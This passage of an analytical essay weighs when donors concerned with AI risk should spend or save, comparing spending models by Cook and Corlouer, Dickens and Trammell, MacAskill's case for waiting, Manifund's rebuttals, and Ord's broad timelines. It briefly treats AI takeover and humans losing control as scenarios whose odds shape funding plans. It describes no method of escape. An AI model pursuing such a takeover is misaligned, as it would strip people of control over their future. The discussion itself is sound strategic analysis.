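| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.9%) | 5 to 6.5% (+1.6%) |

Funders concerned with AI risk were then spending at most about 3% of their capital a year, which was too slow in all nine cases. An extension that varies nearly all the inputs at once also supports faster spending, though at rates near the bottom of the range.

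These improvements are relative, so the absolute gains are smaller. With Cook's standard inputs, the best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of about 32%. A 15% improvement therefore adds about four percentage points, roughly what the funder would gain by starting with a third more money. The write-up is also inconsistent about the improvement in the middle case, giving 14.9% in the results table and about 30% in the discussion.

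The spending rates don't apply directly to an individual donor. Cook assumed that the money committed to AI risk was growing by 20% a year, with the rate falling to 8.5% over about a decade. A fund growing at 20% can spend 12% a year and still get bigger, but a donor who earns 5% would shrink their fund by spending at that rate. However, much of the assumed growth was money that other people would contribute later, which is a reason for donors who already have cash to supply more than their share of the early spending, even if it empties their own funds.

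In the model, the best schedule is generally only 5 to 15% better than spending whatever the fund earns each year and keeping its size constant. With growth of 20%, spending the earnings is already fast, so the comparison doesn't support a donor who gives away a 5% return and keeps the rest.

### Why a hard problem can justify waiting

The hard case has both the highest spending rate in the table and the lowest. The S-shaped curve explains most of this. The inputs for each case imply that the funder is about 5.5 units of preparedness from even odds of success in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one. In the hard case, one more unit raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points today, but by 1.25 points once the chance has reached 50%. Early units are worth buying mainly because they move the funder closer to the steep part of the curve.

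If AGI is probably decades away, a funder facing a hard problem can let the money grow and make a big push later with a larger fund. The best spending rate is then 5 to 6.5% a year, which is close enough to the constant 4% that switching gains little. If the median forecast is only eight years away, money saved for a later push would probably go unused. Half a push is also worth much less than half of a full one, which is probably why the best plan spends 35% a year. If the problem is easy, the funder is already near the steepest part of the curve, so each unit is valuable now and there is less reason to wait.

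The size of the fund matters for the same reason. A funder with ten times the money can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, so it spends a much larger share each year, while one with a tenth of the money saves first. This conflicts with some donors' assumption that large and small funds should spend at the same rate.

A funder can sometimes do better by planning for an AGI arrival date it considers unlikely. Cook and Corlouer found that the model seldom favours saving for late arrival when the funder expects AGI soon. In their example where it does, the median arrival date is 2030, the discount rate is 0.5%, research can largely replace influence, and AGI arriving now would have only a 0.1% chance of going well. The funder saves for later dates, when its spending could make a difference, because nothing it could afford would achieve much if AGI came early.

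Spending faster now makes sense when research can't replace influence, and influence either decays quickly or is about to become much more expensive. In that case, the best schedule can include heavy spending at the start even if the median AI timeline forecast is 2050. Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this possibility because funders who wait can't go back and spend early.

### The same question with a 5% answer

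Dickens had tried a similar calculation in 2021 and got a much slower schedule. In his model, the funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows how much research is enough, and if there is too little when AGI arrives, everyone dies. With a median AGI arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, the funder spent nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% afterwards.

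Cook and Corlouer's shortest median timeline, eight years, gave spending of 25 to 35%. Some of the difference from Dickens's result comes from the date, but most must come from the models. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, moving the median from 2030 to 2050 cuts spending to a third, from 30% to 10%. Using Dickens's model instead, with a median about as close, cuts it to a sixth. A donor with an excellent forecast could still give several times too much or too little if their spending model is wrong.

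The biggest cause is probably the value of money after AGI. In Dickens's model, if humanity survives, the leftover money produces good equal to its logarithm, so every dollar spent on safety has a competing use. In the Cook and Corlouer model, leftover money is worth nothing. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and the best plan was then to spend a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once. He added the value back because he thought the draft made the question trivial, since one should obviously spend a lot on safety if money can buy nothing else.

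Dickens's 2026 method drops that value again, so the same person has got 5% and 20% from fairly similar dates.

Other assumptions widen the gap between the two models. Dickens's 2021 model assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder loses nothing by waiting and then buying a decade's worth at once. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, ten times the spending in one year buys only twice the research, so a funder has to start early and spread the work out. Cook's model also makes influence more expensive each year, which raises early spending, while Dickens's model has no such effect. Cook also assumed faster growth, and lowering it in his model lowers the best spending rate.

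These disagreements are about how the world works, so a better timeline forecast would not resolve them. Averaging the two schedules might help if the truth is somewhere in between, but in both models a single funder controls all the money.

### Trammell's criticisms

The economist Philip Trammell, whose work had supported patient giving, criticised that assumption after reading the Cook and Corlouer model. He thought the model was on roughly the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider what other funders are doing and how they will react, which makes the problem a game. Trammell had modelled it as a simple game, which he said was part of why his conclusions differed.

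The objection matters a great deal for a small donor. Suppose donors together hold $4 billion, the best collective rate is 12%, or $480 million a year, and one donor holds a tenth of the money. If everyone else spends 15% of their share, they give $540 million, and the donor should give nothing this year. If everyone else spends 3%, they give $108 million, and the donor should make up the missing $372 million, which is 93% of the donor's fund. The calculation assumes that the others don't respond. If they give less because the donor gave more, the donor's extra giving mostly lets them postpone their own.

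Cook agreed that this was a fair point. He explained that the project began with s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, a field that had essentially one large funder. Work on extinction risk fits the assumption less well, but he still thought the assumption was good enough, because the people funding that work share a goal and because he doubted that their spending changed AI companies' behaviour much. The first reason is weaker now than it was in 2022. Funders who share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe can still disagree about when AI will arrive, and one who expects it in 2040 will save while one who expects it in 2028 spends.

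Trammell also found a mistake in how the model handles a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known, short time away. After the alarm, the funder can spend some of the remaining money in a final push. In the published results, being able to spend 10% of the remaining money over six months raised U by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Oddly, an alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

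Cook had lowered the exponent on late research from 0.3 to 0.05 to make it less productive, but whether that works depends on the units of money. Measured in millions, $400 million of spending produces 400^0.3 ≈ 6.0 units of research before the alarm and 400^0.05 ≈ 1.3 after it. Measured in billions, the same spending produces 0.76 units before and 0.96 after, which makes late research more productive. The choice of units should make no difference, so Trammell advised anyone who wanted numbers to start from this model but check the details very carefully. He considered its mistakes large enough to make the numerical results unreliable.

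Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error can't affect them. He had also measured money in millions, which kept the effect in the intended direction. He proposed keeping the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiplying the late returns by a constant, but later wrote that he had not recalculated the results that way. The 36% and 56% figures therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice of units, though this mistake does not affect the table of spending rates.

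However, the main results leave out the alarm. Cook noted that they probably overstate how fast to spend before a warning if there will be many good ways to spend money after it. He still favours more aggressive giving, because he doubts that capital will be useful after AGI. He guesses that humans will most likely lose control or die out, and he expects even most of the good outcomes to be too strange for ordinary wealth to matter much.

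### What has changed since 2022

The timelines are the most obvious input to replace. Cook cited a median of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus, but by mid-2026 the site's median for the first general AI system was November 2030. That is about four years away, and the earliest median in the 2022 table was eight years away, so no column of the table fits it. Cook's log-normal curve also puts little probability on the first few years. A donor who takes the November 2026 forecasts seriously would have to raise that probability, and both corrections favour faster spending.

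The model's financial figures went out of date within weeks. Cook's starting capital of $4 billion was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. The 20% growth rate also depended on that fortune, and without it the same estimates imply growth of about 6% a year since 2015. In the model, a smaller fund and slower growth both favour slower spending, so by that standard a funder who followed the published rates in 2023 would probably have spent too fast.

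Anthropic's shares have since pushed the estimate in the other direction. If the founders gave 15% of their $112 billion, the share Cook assumed for other donors, to reducing AI risk, they would give almost $17 billion, more than four times his starting capital. In his model, a larger fund should spend faster. But nobody knows what share the founders will choose, and Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing to ask for some of the money.

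The figure of at most 3% for current spending is also old. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of that money, has more assets than before and wants to spend them faster.

It is less clear that funders are spending a larger share of what they have. Before Anthropic listed, people in the field estimated that $40 billion to nearly $100 billion was likely to go to AI safety, most of it in the company's shares. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is 2% to 5% of that, about the same proportion as in 2022. Unlike in 2022, most of the owners can't sell yet, so for now the faster spending has to come from donors whose money is already in cash.

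## The case for saving most of the money until AI transforms the economy

Philip Trammell, the economist who objected to the single funder in Cook and Corlouer's model, worked out much of the theory behind patient philanthropy. Part of its appeal is compound growth. $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes $17 million after 200 years, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*. Most people would rather have money sooner, so interest partly compensates them for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live earns the same interest but doesn't mind the wait.

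Roughly, waiting wins if investments return more than the donor's discount rate. This rate needn't include any impatience. It covers whatever could make a future dollar less useful than a present one, such as the chance that the fund's managers waste it or that humanity dies out. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the resulting spending rule, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928 and which Trammell put into its present form. If spending x does x^η of good, as before, and the donor earns r and has a discount rate of δ, the share of the fund to give each year is:

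(δ − η·r)/(1 − η)

At η = ½, the share of the fund that a donor gives away each year is twice the discount rate, minus the return. A donor who earns 5% and has a discount rate of 3% gives away 1% a year. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the share is zero, because the donor can always do better by waiting longer.

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast implies hazard rates of about 10% a year at the low end. Adding a 10% yearly chance that AI arrives and makes money useless raises the discount rate to 13% and the share to spend from 1% to 21%, about what Dickens's method recommends for the first year. A perfectly patient donor should therefore spend quickly if they expect AI to arrive soon and make money worthless.

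A donor can avoid that conclusion by denying that money becomes worthless, which removes the extra ten points from the discount rate, or by earning more than 26% a year, which makes the formula give zero again. But high returns alone are a poor reason to wait. If money does become worthless, a donor who keeps waiting accepts near-certain failure in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous fund.

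*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) argues that a patient donor who funds the same thing as less patient donors has to consider how their spending changes everyone else's. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021), the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. Donors with different AI timelines are in much the same position. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2045 could leave this year's grants to people who expect it in 2029, as long as those people have enough money to make them.

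Will MacAskill wants donors to save for a workforce of AI researchers that doesn't exist yet, so they can't give it the money now. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that recipients could invest the money themselves. That is a good objection when the recipients already exist, because a charity working on AI can keep a reserve, and a donor who trusts it gains little by holding the money on its behalf. It doesn't apply to recipients that don't exist yet.

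### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill thinks donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline and should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion instead of before it. He made this case to Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 conversation from Forethought, the research organisation where they both work. The research they discuss is at an early stage.

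One reason to wait is that donors would have much more money to give. MacAskill and Davidson think returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible for a donor who takes transformative AI seriously, and believe the market has not priced it in. Over four years, tenfold growth would mean a return of 78% a year, and hundredfold growth 216%.

The other reason to save is that each dollar might buy more later. Large donors today often run out of people before they run out of money. An AI that can fully replace a human worker would remove that limit, because donors could buy skilled work without recruiting, training or managing anyone.

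AI would also change relative prices by making intellectual work cheap, and MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. A donor could pay for AI systems to do research in fields that few others would fund. Their examples include biodefence, information security, interpretability (working out what is going on inside an AI system), population ethics and social choice theory. Donors could also try to stop a small elite from keeping superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice to itself.

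MacAskill's most serious doubt about the plan is that giving well on a large scale may depend on repeated trials in the real world, and no amount of AI labour can make a two-year trial finish in a week. If this is the main limit on giving well, he worries that the whole argument might fail, because a donor would reach the intelligence explosion with a huge fund and little idea of what works.

Another problem is that new donors may fund the best opportunities first, and opportunities may be worse in a richer world. Too much money at once can also distort a field or attract grifters.

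Donors can also change their minds over a long saving period, which philosophers call value drift. MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind themselves in advance, such as irrevocably giving the fund to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. In America, that would conflict with waiting because private foundations must generally pay out 5% a year. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give only 5% of their current budget in total before the end of 2029. A donor-advised fund has no such payout requirement, but it commits the donor only to giving the money to charity.

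The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably mainly because the hiring limit rarely affects them. Someone with $50,000 can usually find a good project that needs it now. Dickens's problem may be closer to a small donor's than to a billionaire's.

### How critics replied

In August 2026 Manifund replied that a large donor should give away 30 to 50% of the fund by the end of 2029. Spread evenly, that is about 9 to 15% of the original fund a year, compared with 1.5% under MacAskill's figure. Dickens's method starts faster, paying out a fifth of the fund in its first year. Manifund has an interest in faster giving because it distributes donors' money and suggests itself as one possible recipient.

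The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their percentages. MacAskill wants donors to fund the good opportunities that exist now, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He adds that the best use of money may often be to spend it now on whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund answers that ordinary grants already do this, by starting organisations that need years to become good at something and by giving donors practice and results to learn from. If so, MacAskill's own doubt about learning supports a bigger early budget.

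Manifund also thinks he underestimates how much money donors can use today. Its main example is politics. It estimates spending on the 2026 American elections at $20 billion, and thinks wise leadership during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. This is a fair answer to the claim that opportunities run out at a few hundred million dollars, but it doesn't show that another billion would change who wins.

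Some preparation can't wait until AI transforms the economy. Denkenberger, a commenter on a forum copy of Manifund's reply, mentions growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Hiring more AI labour doesn't make crops grow faster. Denkenberger expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI gets close, so this work would have to finish before then.

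Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #181*, is much harsher and calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He thinks that by the time the saved money is available, everyone will be dead, humanity will already have lost, or things will be going well, with abundant funding and the opportunities to make the most difference gone. He accepts that donors can hedge across possible futures and doesn't object to people saving for themselves. But he thinks investing in AI to give more later is a very bad bet that, if anything, speeds up the problem.

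Carol N, who posted the forum copy of Manifund's reply, suggests a reason for the disagreement. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some possible futures are still far better than others, so steering towards the best ones is worth more than preventing extinction. It may also be easier to see how to steer once the explosion has begun. Mowshowitz mostly wants to prevent the catastrophe, which a donor can't do afterwards.

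This seems right, so when to spend depends partly on the cause. Someone funding research to keep AI under human control has to spend before humans lose that control. A donor who funds work on how to divide the benefits of AI can wait longer, but is relying on other donors to help humanity reach the point where there are benefits to divide.

### What money could buy during and after the transition

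In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) considers only two outcomes. If superintelligence goes horribly, the donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help. Both outcomes seem to favour giving to global health now.

Caleb Maresca replied to ScienceMon that there are many outcomes in between. AI could displace nearly all human labour, leaving billions of people out of work with few savings, while the returns to capital rise. A donor who had saved would then have more money and more people to help. Animals might still need help even if everything went well for humans.

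*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the economic case for saving. Today a rich person who wants something done has to find capable people and persuade them to do it. As AI replaces labour, the same person can buy the result directly, for example by paying for a data centre. Money therefore gets more done, while people without it lose influence because states and companies no longer need their work. Radical redistribution seems unlikely in this account, so wealth from before the transition would still matter.

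The argument assumes that property rights survive and that the owners of the best AI will sell its work to anyone who can pay. Manifund is more worried about who would be in control. It interprets MacAskill's plan as giving AIs hundreds of billions of dollars and asking them to solve alignment, the problem of making AI want what humans want. Manifund thinks this comes close to letting AI take over, and would prefer to use AI for good on a growing scale while humans still have some control.

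Jackson Wagner, who also answered ScienceMon, expects money to stop mattering eventually, as Cook does. But Wagner thinks that unless AI seizes control within hours or weeks, there will probably first be a period when roughly human-level AI is transforming the economy and ordinary people can still affect the outcome. Donors would then have more money than today and a clearer idea of what matters, but so would everyone else, and less of the important work would be neglected.

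That is a more modest claim than saying capital will matter more than ever, but it is enough for MacAskill's plan, which requires money to stay useful only long enough for donors to buy things that matter.

### Whether other donors will get richer just as fast

Manifund's main financial objection to waiting is that a donor's share of all giving could shrink even as their money grows. Suppose a donor can give a billion dollars this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money grows to ten billion. Manifund expects $100 billion a year of new giving, nearly all from people who hold AI shares. If those shares also grow tenfold, the new giving becomes a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's ten billion equals 1% of that.

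In this example, the donor's share falls because money that its owners can't yet spend becomes available. Growth doesn't affect the share because it is the same for everybody. Manifund also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share, which would mean that a field with a thousand times as much money does no more good in total.

The x^η rule gives a less extreme answer. Suppose everyone's investments grow by a factor of m, and new donors increase total giving by a further factor of k. A small donor who waits then has m dollars for every dollar they started with, but each does less good because the field has km times as much money. The saved money does m^η/k^(1−η) times as much good as it would have done at the start, so waiting does more good if m is greater than k^((1−η)/η). As η approaches zero, m^η approaches 1, so investment growth stops affecting the result, as Manifund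 assumes. At η = ½, waiting does more good if m is greater than k.

The size of k depends on how fast the new donors give. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Ransohoff estimates the whole wave at $370 billion. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July conversation in Asterisk, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put it at perhaps $400 billion and thought giving 10% of it a year was not a crazy assumption. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave about 1 to 1.5% a year, even with public campaigns. MacAskill's recommended 5% by the end of 2029 works out to about the same rate, so wealthy donors could follow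 his advice without giving faster than usual.

Cook used 15% as the share of giving that goes to AI safety for donors in general. If the same share of the new giving went to AI safety, Berger's rate would add $6 billion a year to the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, and a rate of 1% would add $0.6 billion. The table shows how many times the donor's money must grow for waiting to be better than giving now. In the last column, all of Manifund's $100 billion goes to AI safety.

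| How fast returns diminish | New donors give 1% a year | New donors give 10% a year | $100 billion a year, all to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.3 | 1.9 times | 29 times | about 11,500 times |
| η = 0.5 | 1.3 times | 4.2 times | 55 times |
| η = 0.9 | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

MacAskill's figure of 10 to 100 times is enough in most of these cases, so Manifund's objection does not refute him unless the new money is very large or returns diminish very quickly. AI workers would also help his case by making the same spending do more good. If it did twice as much good during the intelligence explosion, the thresholds in the middle row would fall by three quarters. But every figure depends on the donor's investments keeping up with everyone else's. A donor who held an ordinary index fund while the AI companies' owners got ten times richer would do much worse.

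Anthropic's share price shows how closely the wealth of these donors follows AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. When the company filed to go public in October, the founders' combined stake was worth about $99 billion at the latest private price, which Sataua (2026) used to value their pledge in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the listing price in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, about 40% more, although no one had promised to give more. A saver needed the same gain to keep up with the pledge.

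The same is true of the company's other charitable plans. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of $80 billion for a Public Benefit Fund holding Anthropic shares, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matches. The shares then fell 13% on their second day of trading. A donor who saves in AI shares will therefore tend to gain and lose money at the same time as other donors, whereas someone who wants to fill funding gaps would want to have more when others have less.

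Manifund is probably right that the new donors' wealth will grow along with AI investments, but their giving may not. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients. The Public Benefit Fund is more certain because it has already received its shares, but the value of all this giving depends on the share price, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes.

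There are other reasons to expect slow giving. In the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, very rich people promise to donate most of their fortunes. Two advisers to tech philanthropists, writing in Fortune (2026), call the follow-through "underwhelming". The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away a billion dollars by the end of this year, which is less than half a percent of the stake Ransohoff valued. Reich expects wealth advisers to steer newly rich employees towards donor-advised funds, where the money can sit indefinitely. Berger is less worried because he believes these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answers that some donors leave their money there for a lifetime, which the average doesn't show.

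Reich also explains why this wave could be faster. People who expect AI to create abundance within ten or twenty years should expect fewer causes to need their money afterwards, and should give much more each year before then. If many of them instead accept MacAskill's argument and wait, money will be plentiful during the intelligence explosion and scarce in the years before it. Each donor who waits therefore makes waiting less attractive for the next.

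### If AI comes late, or all at once

MacAskill's plan depends on AI arriving within the saving period, the donor's assets doing very well, and the transition being slow enough for the donor to spend the money during it. If each of these had a 70% chance and they were independent, all three would happen about a third of the time. To be worth saving, a dollar would then have to do nearly three times as much good when the plan worked as a dollar given today, assuming it did none when the plan failed. But the three are linked. AI shares should do best if AI comes early, which improves the odds of the plan working, but the fast progress that brings AI early could also make the transition short.

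Suppose AI transforms the economy late, in 2045. A donor has 100 units in AI shares and gives away 5 by the end of 2029. AI progress then stalls, the shares lose half their value, and the donor earns an ordinary 5% a year until 2045. By then the fund is back to about 99 units. It would have been nearly 200 if the shares had held their value.

If transformative AI arrives late, the donor is therefore back in the position Trammell described, earning ordinary returns over a longer wait. A saved dollar can still do plenty of good, so counting it as zero above was too harsh. But the donor has lost nineteen years of early grants and the organisations and experience those grants might have produced. There is also more time for value drift. And the plan has no obvious point at which to give up, because a donor waiting for an intelligence explosion can always decide to wait one more year.

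Transformative AI could also arrive sooner than the donor expects. MacAskill's 5% figure makes sense only if most of the intelligence explosion happens after 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect unless someone slows development, a donor who saves until 2029 could still hold 95% of the fund when the explosion is over. MacAskill's reasoning supports spending during the explosion, whatever year it happens, so a donor who follows it needs to watch for the explosion rather than wait for a set date.

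Saving works worst if the transition is sudden, because the fund is then at its largest and the donor has almost no time to spend it. Suppose a $10 billion fund has grown tenfold, the donor starts spending when the automated coder arrives, and money stops mattering at superintelligence. Lifland's estimate of the gap between those milestones implies a 30% chance that the donor has less than a year to spend $100 billion. Berger compares $40 billion a year to five Gates Foundations, so the donor would have to build the equivalent of more than twelve from scratch. AI staff might handle the paperwork, but they couldn't provide the years of trial and error that MacAskill fears good giving needs.

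The donor must also be able to sell their assets in time. Many Anthropic employees are still waiting to sell most of their shares, so a transition this winter would come too early for them.

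## Planning for a wide range of dates

Donors who spend fast are counting on AI to arrive soon, while those who save for the intelligence explosion are counting on it to come when their assets are doing well. Toby Ord thinks nobody knows enough to count on either. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), he argues that when experts keep disagreeing about a date, people should adopt a broad distribution over possible dates rather than a short or long timeline.

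Someone who gives a narrow range of dates must believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the question more clearly. Ord points out that those people do see it more clearly about half the time. They also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Experts' distributions are also broad. In the leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

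Much of this evidence is from 2023, and most forecasts have shortened since, so averaging the older forecasts would give too little weight to the next few years. But Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises a July interview in which Ord's median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out AGI arriving within nine months.

In a reply to Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that distributions should be wide but put a 50% chance on full automation of AI research and development within five years. Taking other experts' views into account makes Greenblatt's distribution a little wider and its median later, but not by enough to change the plan. People who accept Ord's argument can therefore still disagree about the median.

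### A project that takes five years

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book before AI transformed the world. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years a book needs. If the book would be worthless in that case but would otherwise do all the good he hoped for, its expected value falls by only a fifth.

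The same calculation works for any slow project. The share of its value that it keeps is the chance, read from the survival curve, that the AI milestone has not been reached by the time the project pays off. On Ord's distribution, that chance is 80% after five years, so the book has to be 1.25 times as good as something that pays off at once. On Kokotajlo's distribution from the same month, which was for a slightly different milestone, the chance was about half, so the book would have to be about twice as good.

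Neither number is a high bar for an outstanding project. Ord told Wiblin that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's expected value hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members. But a founder's example of an organisation that succeeded is a poor guide to the average new one, and donors have to choose before they know whether an organisation will succeed. Ord's more cautious guess is that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

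A late arrival also changes which projects are worth funding. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. A project built around one company's safety team or one administration's priorities could be completed on time and still be useless. Ord therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to focus less on the details of today's world and to consider approaches that wouldn't work yet.

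### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. A community hedges when it gives early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. It bets when it acts as though early arrival were certain and drops everything that would take longer. He thinks governments hedge far too little. People who work on AI safety hedge a lot, and he suspects some of them of betting, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

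Ord doesn't think each person has to hedge. In the interview with Wiblin, he favours specialising, so that people who can achieve something now carry on with it and people who have a rare chance to build an institution over ten years take it. The community as a whole then covers the range of dates. A donor can likewise put an entire fund into one horizon, provided other donors cover the rest. That requires some knowledge of what the others fund, which Ord says is hard to get.

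Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling foolish. A donor who funds a five-year project will feel like a "chump" if AI arrives in the fourth year, but the grant may still have been the best choice given what the donor knew.

### Probability times leverage

How much effort to devote to a possible date depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage. A date with a 20% chance deserves as much effort as one with a 60% chance if it has three times the leverage.

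In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that the good done by work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. That value may depend on when AI arrives. They argue that people overlook this when they assume, as they often do, that early dates have more leverage because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and the risk of disaster is higher.

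Taylor and MacAskill compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future, which requires avoiding four separate failures. They each estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the earlier ones had been avoided, and multiplied the four chances together. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

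| Chance that, without an AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war, does lasting damage | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
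| All four together | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that arrival in 2035 would be 55 to 90% better than arrival in 2045, mostly because China is more likely to be leading by then, and the note predicts more concentrated power in that case. The upper figure seems to contain an error, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 16%, not the 14% given in the note. Correcting this changes the range to roughly 60 to 75%.

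These are very rough estimates. Taylor describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the last of the four. They disagree about the overall value by a factor of four or five. Their ratios between dates are similar, but they work together and drew on each other's arguments, so their agreement is not independent. Before doing the exercise, both thought the future would probably be better if AI came later. Afterwards they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank 2027 highest. They think the important part is including the value of the future at all.

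If the ratios are roughly right, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on AI arriving in 2027 only when they can reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as if it arrives in 2035. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, since they can start today and skilled people will be the scarcest resource if AI comes soon. MacAskill and Taylor recommend that funders focus on dates nearer 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. A later arrival also gives organisations time to grow, and the transition would probably be slower, allowing funders to buy AI labour.

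Like the case for saving, this applies mainly to very large funders. A small donor who knows of a good project that large funders have missed is more like the researcher than like a large funder.

Which dates to plan for depends on the cause as well as the size of the fund. Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, is useful only if AI does not take over. MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, so they tentatively aim this work at dates more than ten years away. They are unsure whether the work would also achieve more by then, because researchers would understand the problems better but would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

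### A decision that leverage reverses

In *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 Coefficient Giving post, Trevor Levin works through a decision whose answer depends on how much of this a person includes. Someone could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036.

If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the job and the degree are equally valuable. The job gives seven years of work before then, and the degree gives five years that count for 1.4 each, which is also seven. With a distribution of arrival dates, the degree is slightly better, because AI may arrive late enough for the extra effectiveness to outweigh the two years of work lost to studying.

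Levin then replaces the date of AI's arrival with the dates of the most important decisions about it, since many of these will come years before or after the technical milestone. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. A simple way to score the options is to add up the importance that falls in each one's working years before 2037, then multiply the degree's total by 1.4. The job scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and the degree scores 63 (1.4 × (25 + 20)).

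The last step is to adjust for leverage. Levin triples the weight on the years before 2029, leaves the weight on 2029 to 2036 unchanged, and divides the weight on later years by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The decision was close before this step, but the job now scores 87 and the degree 61.

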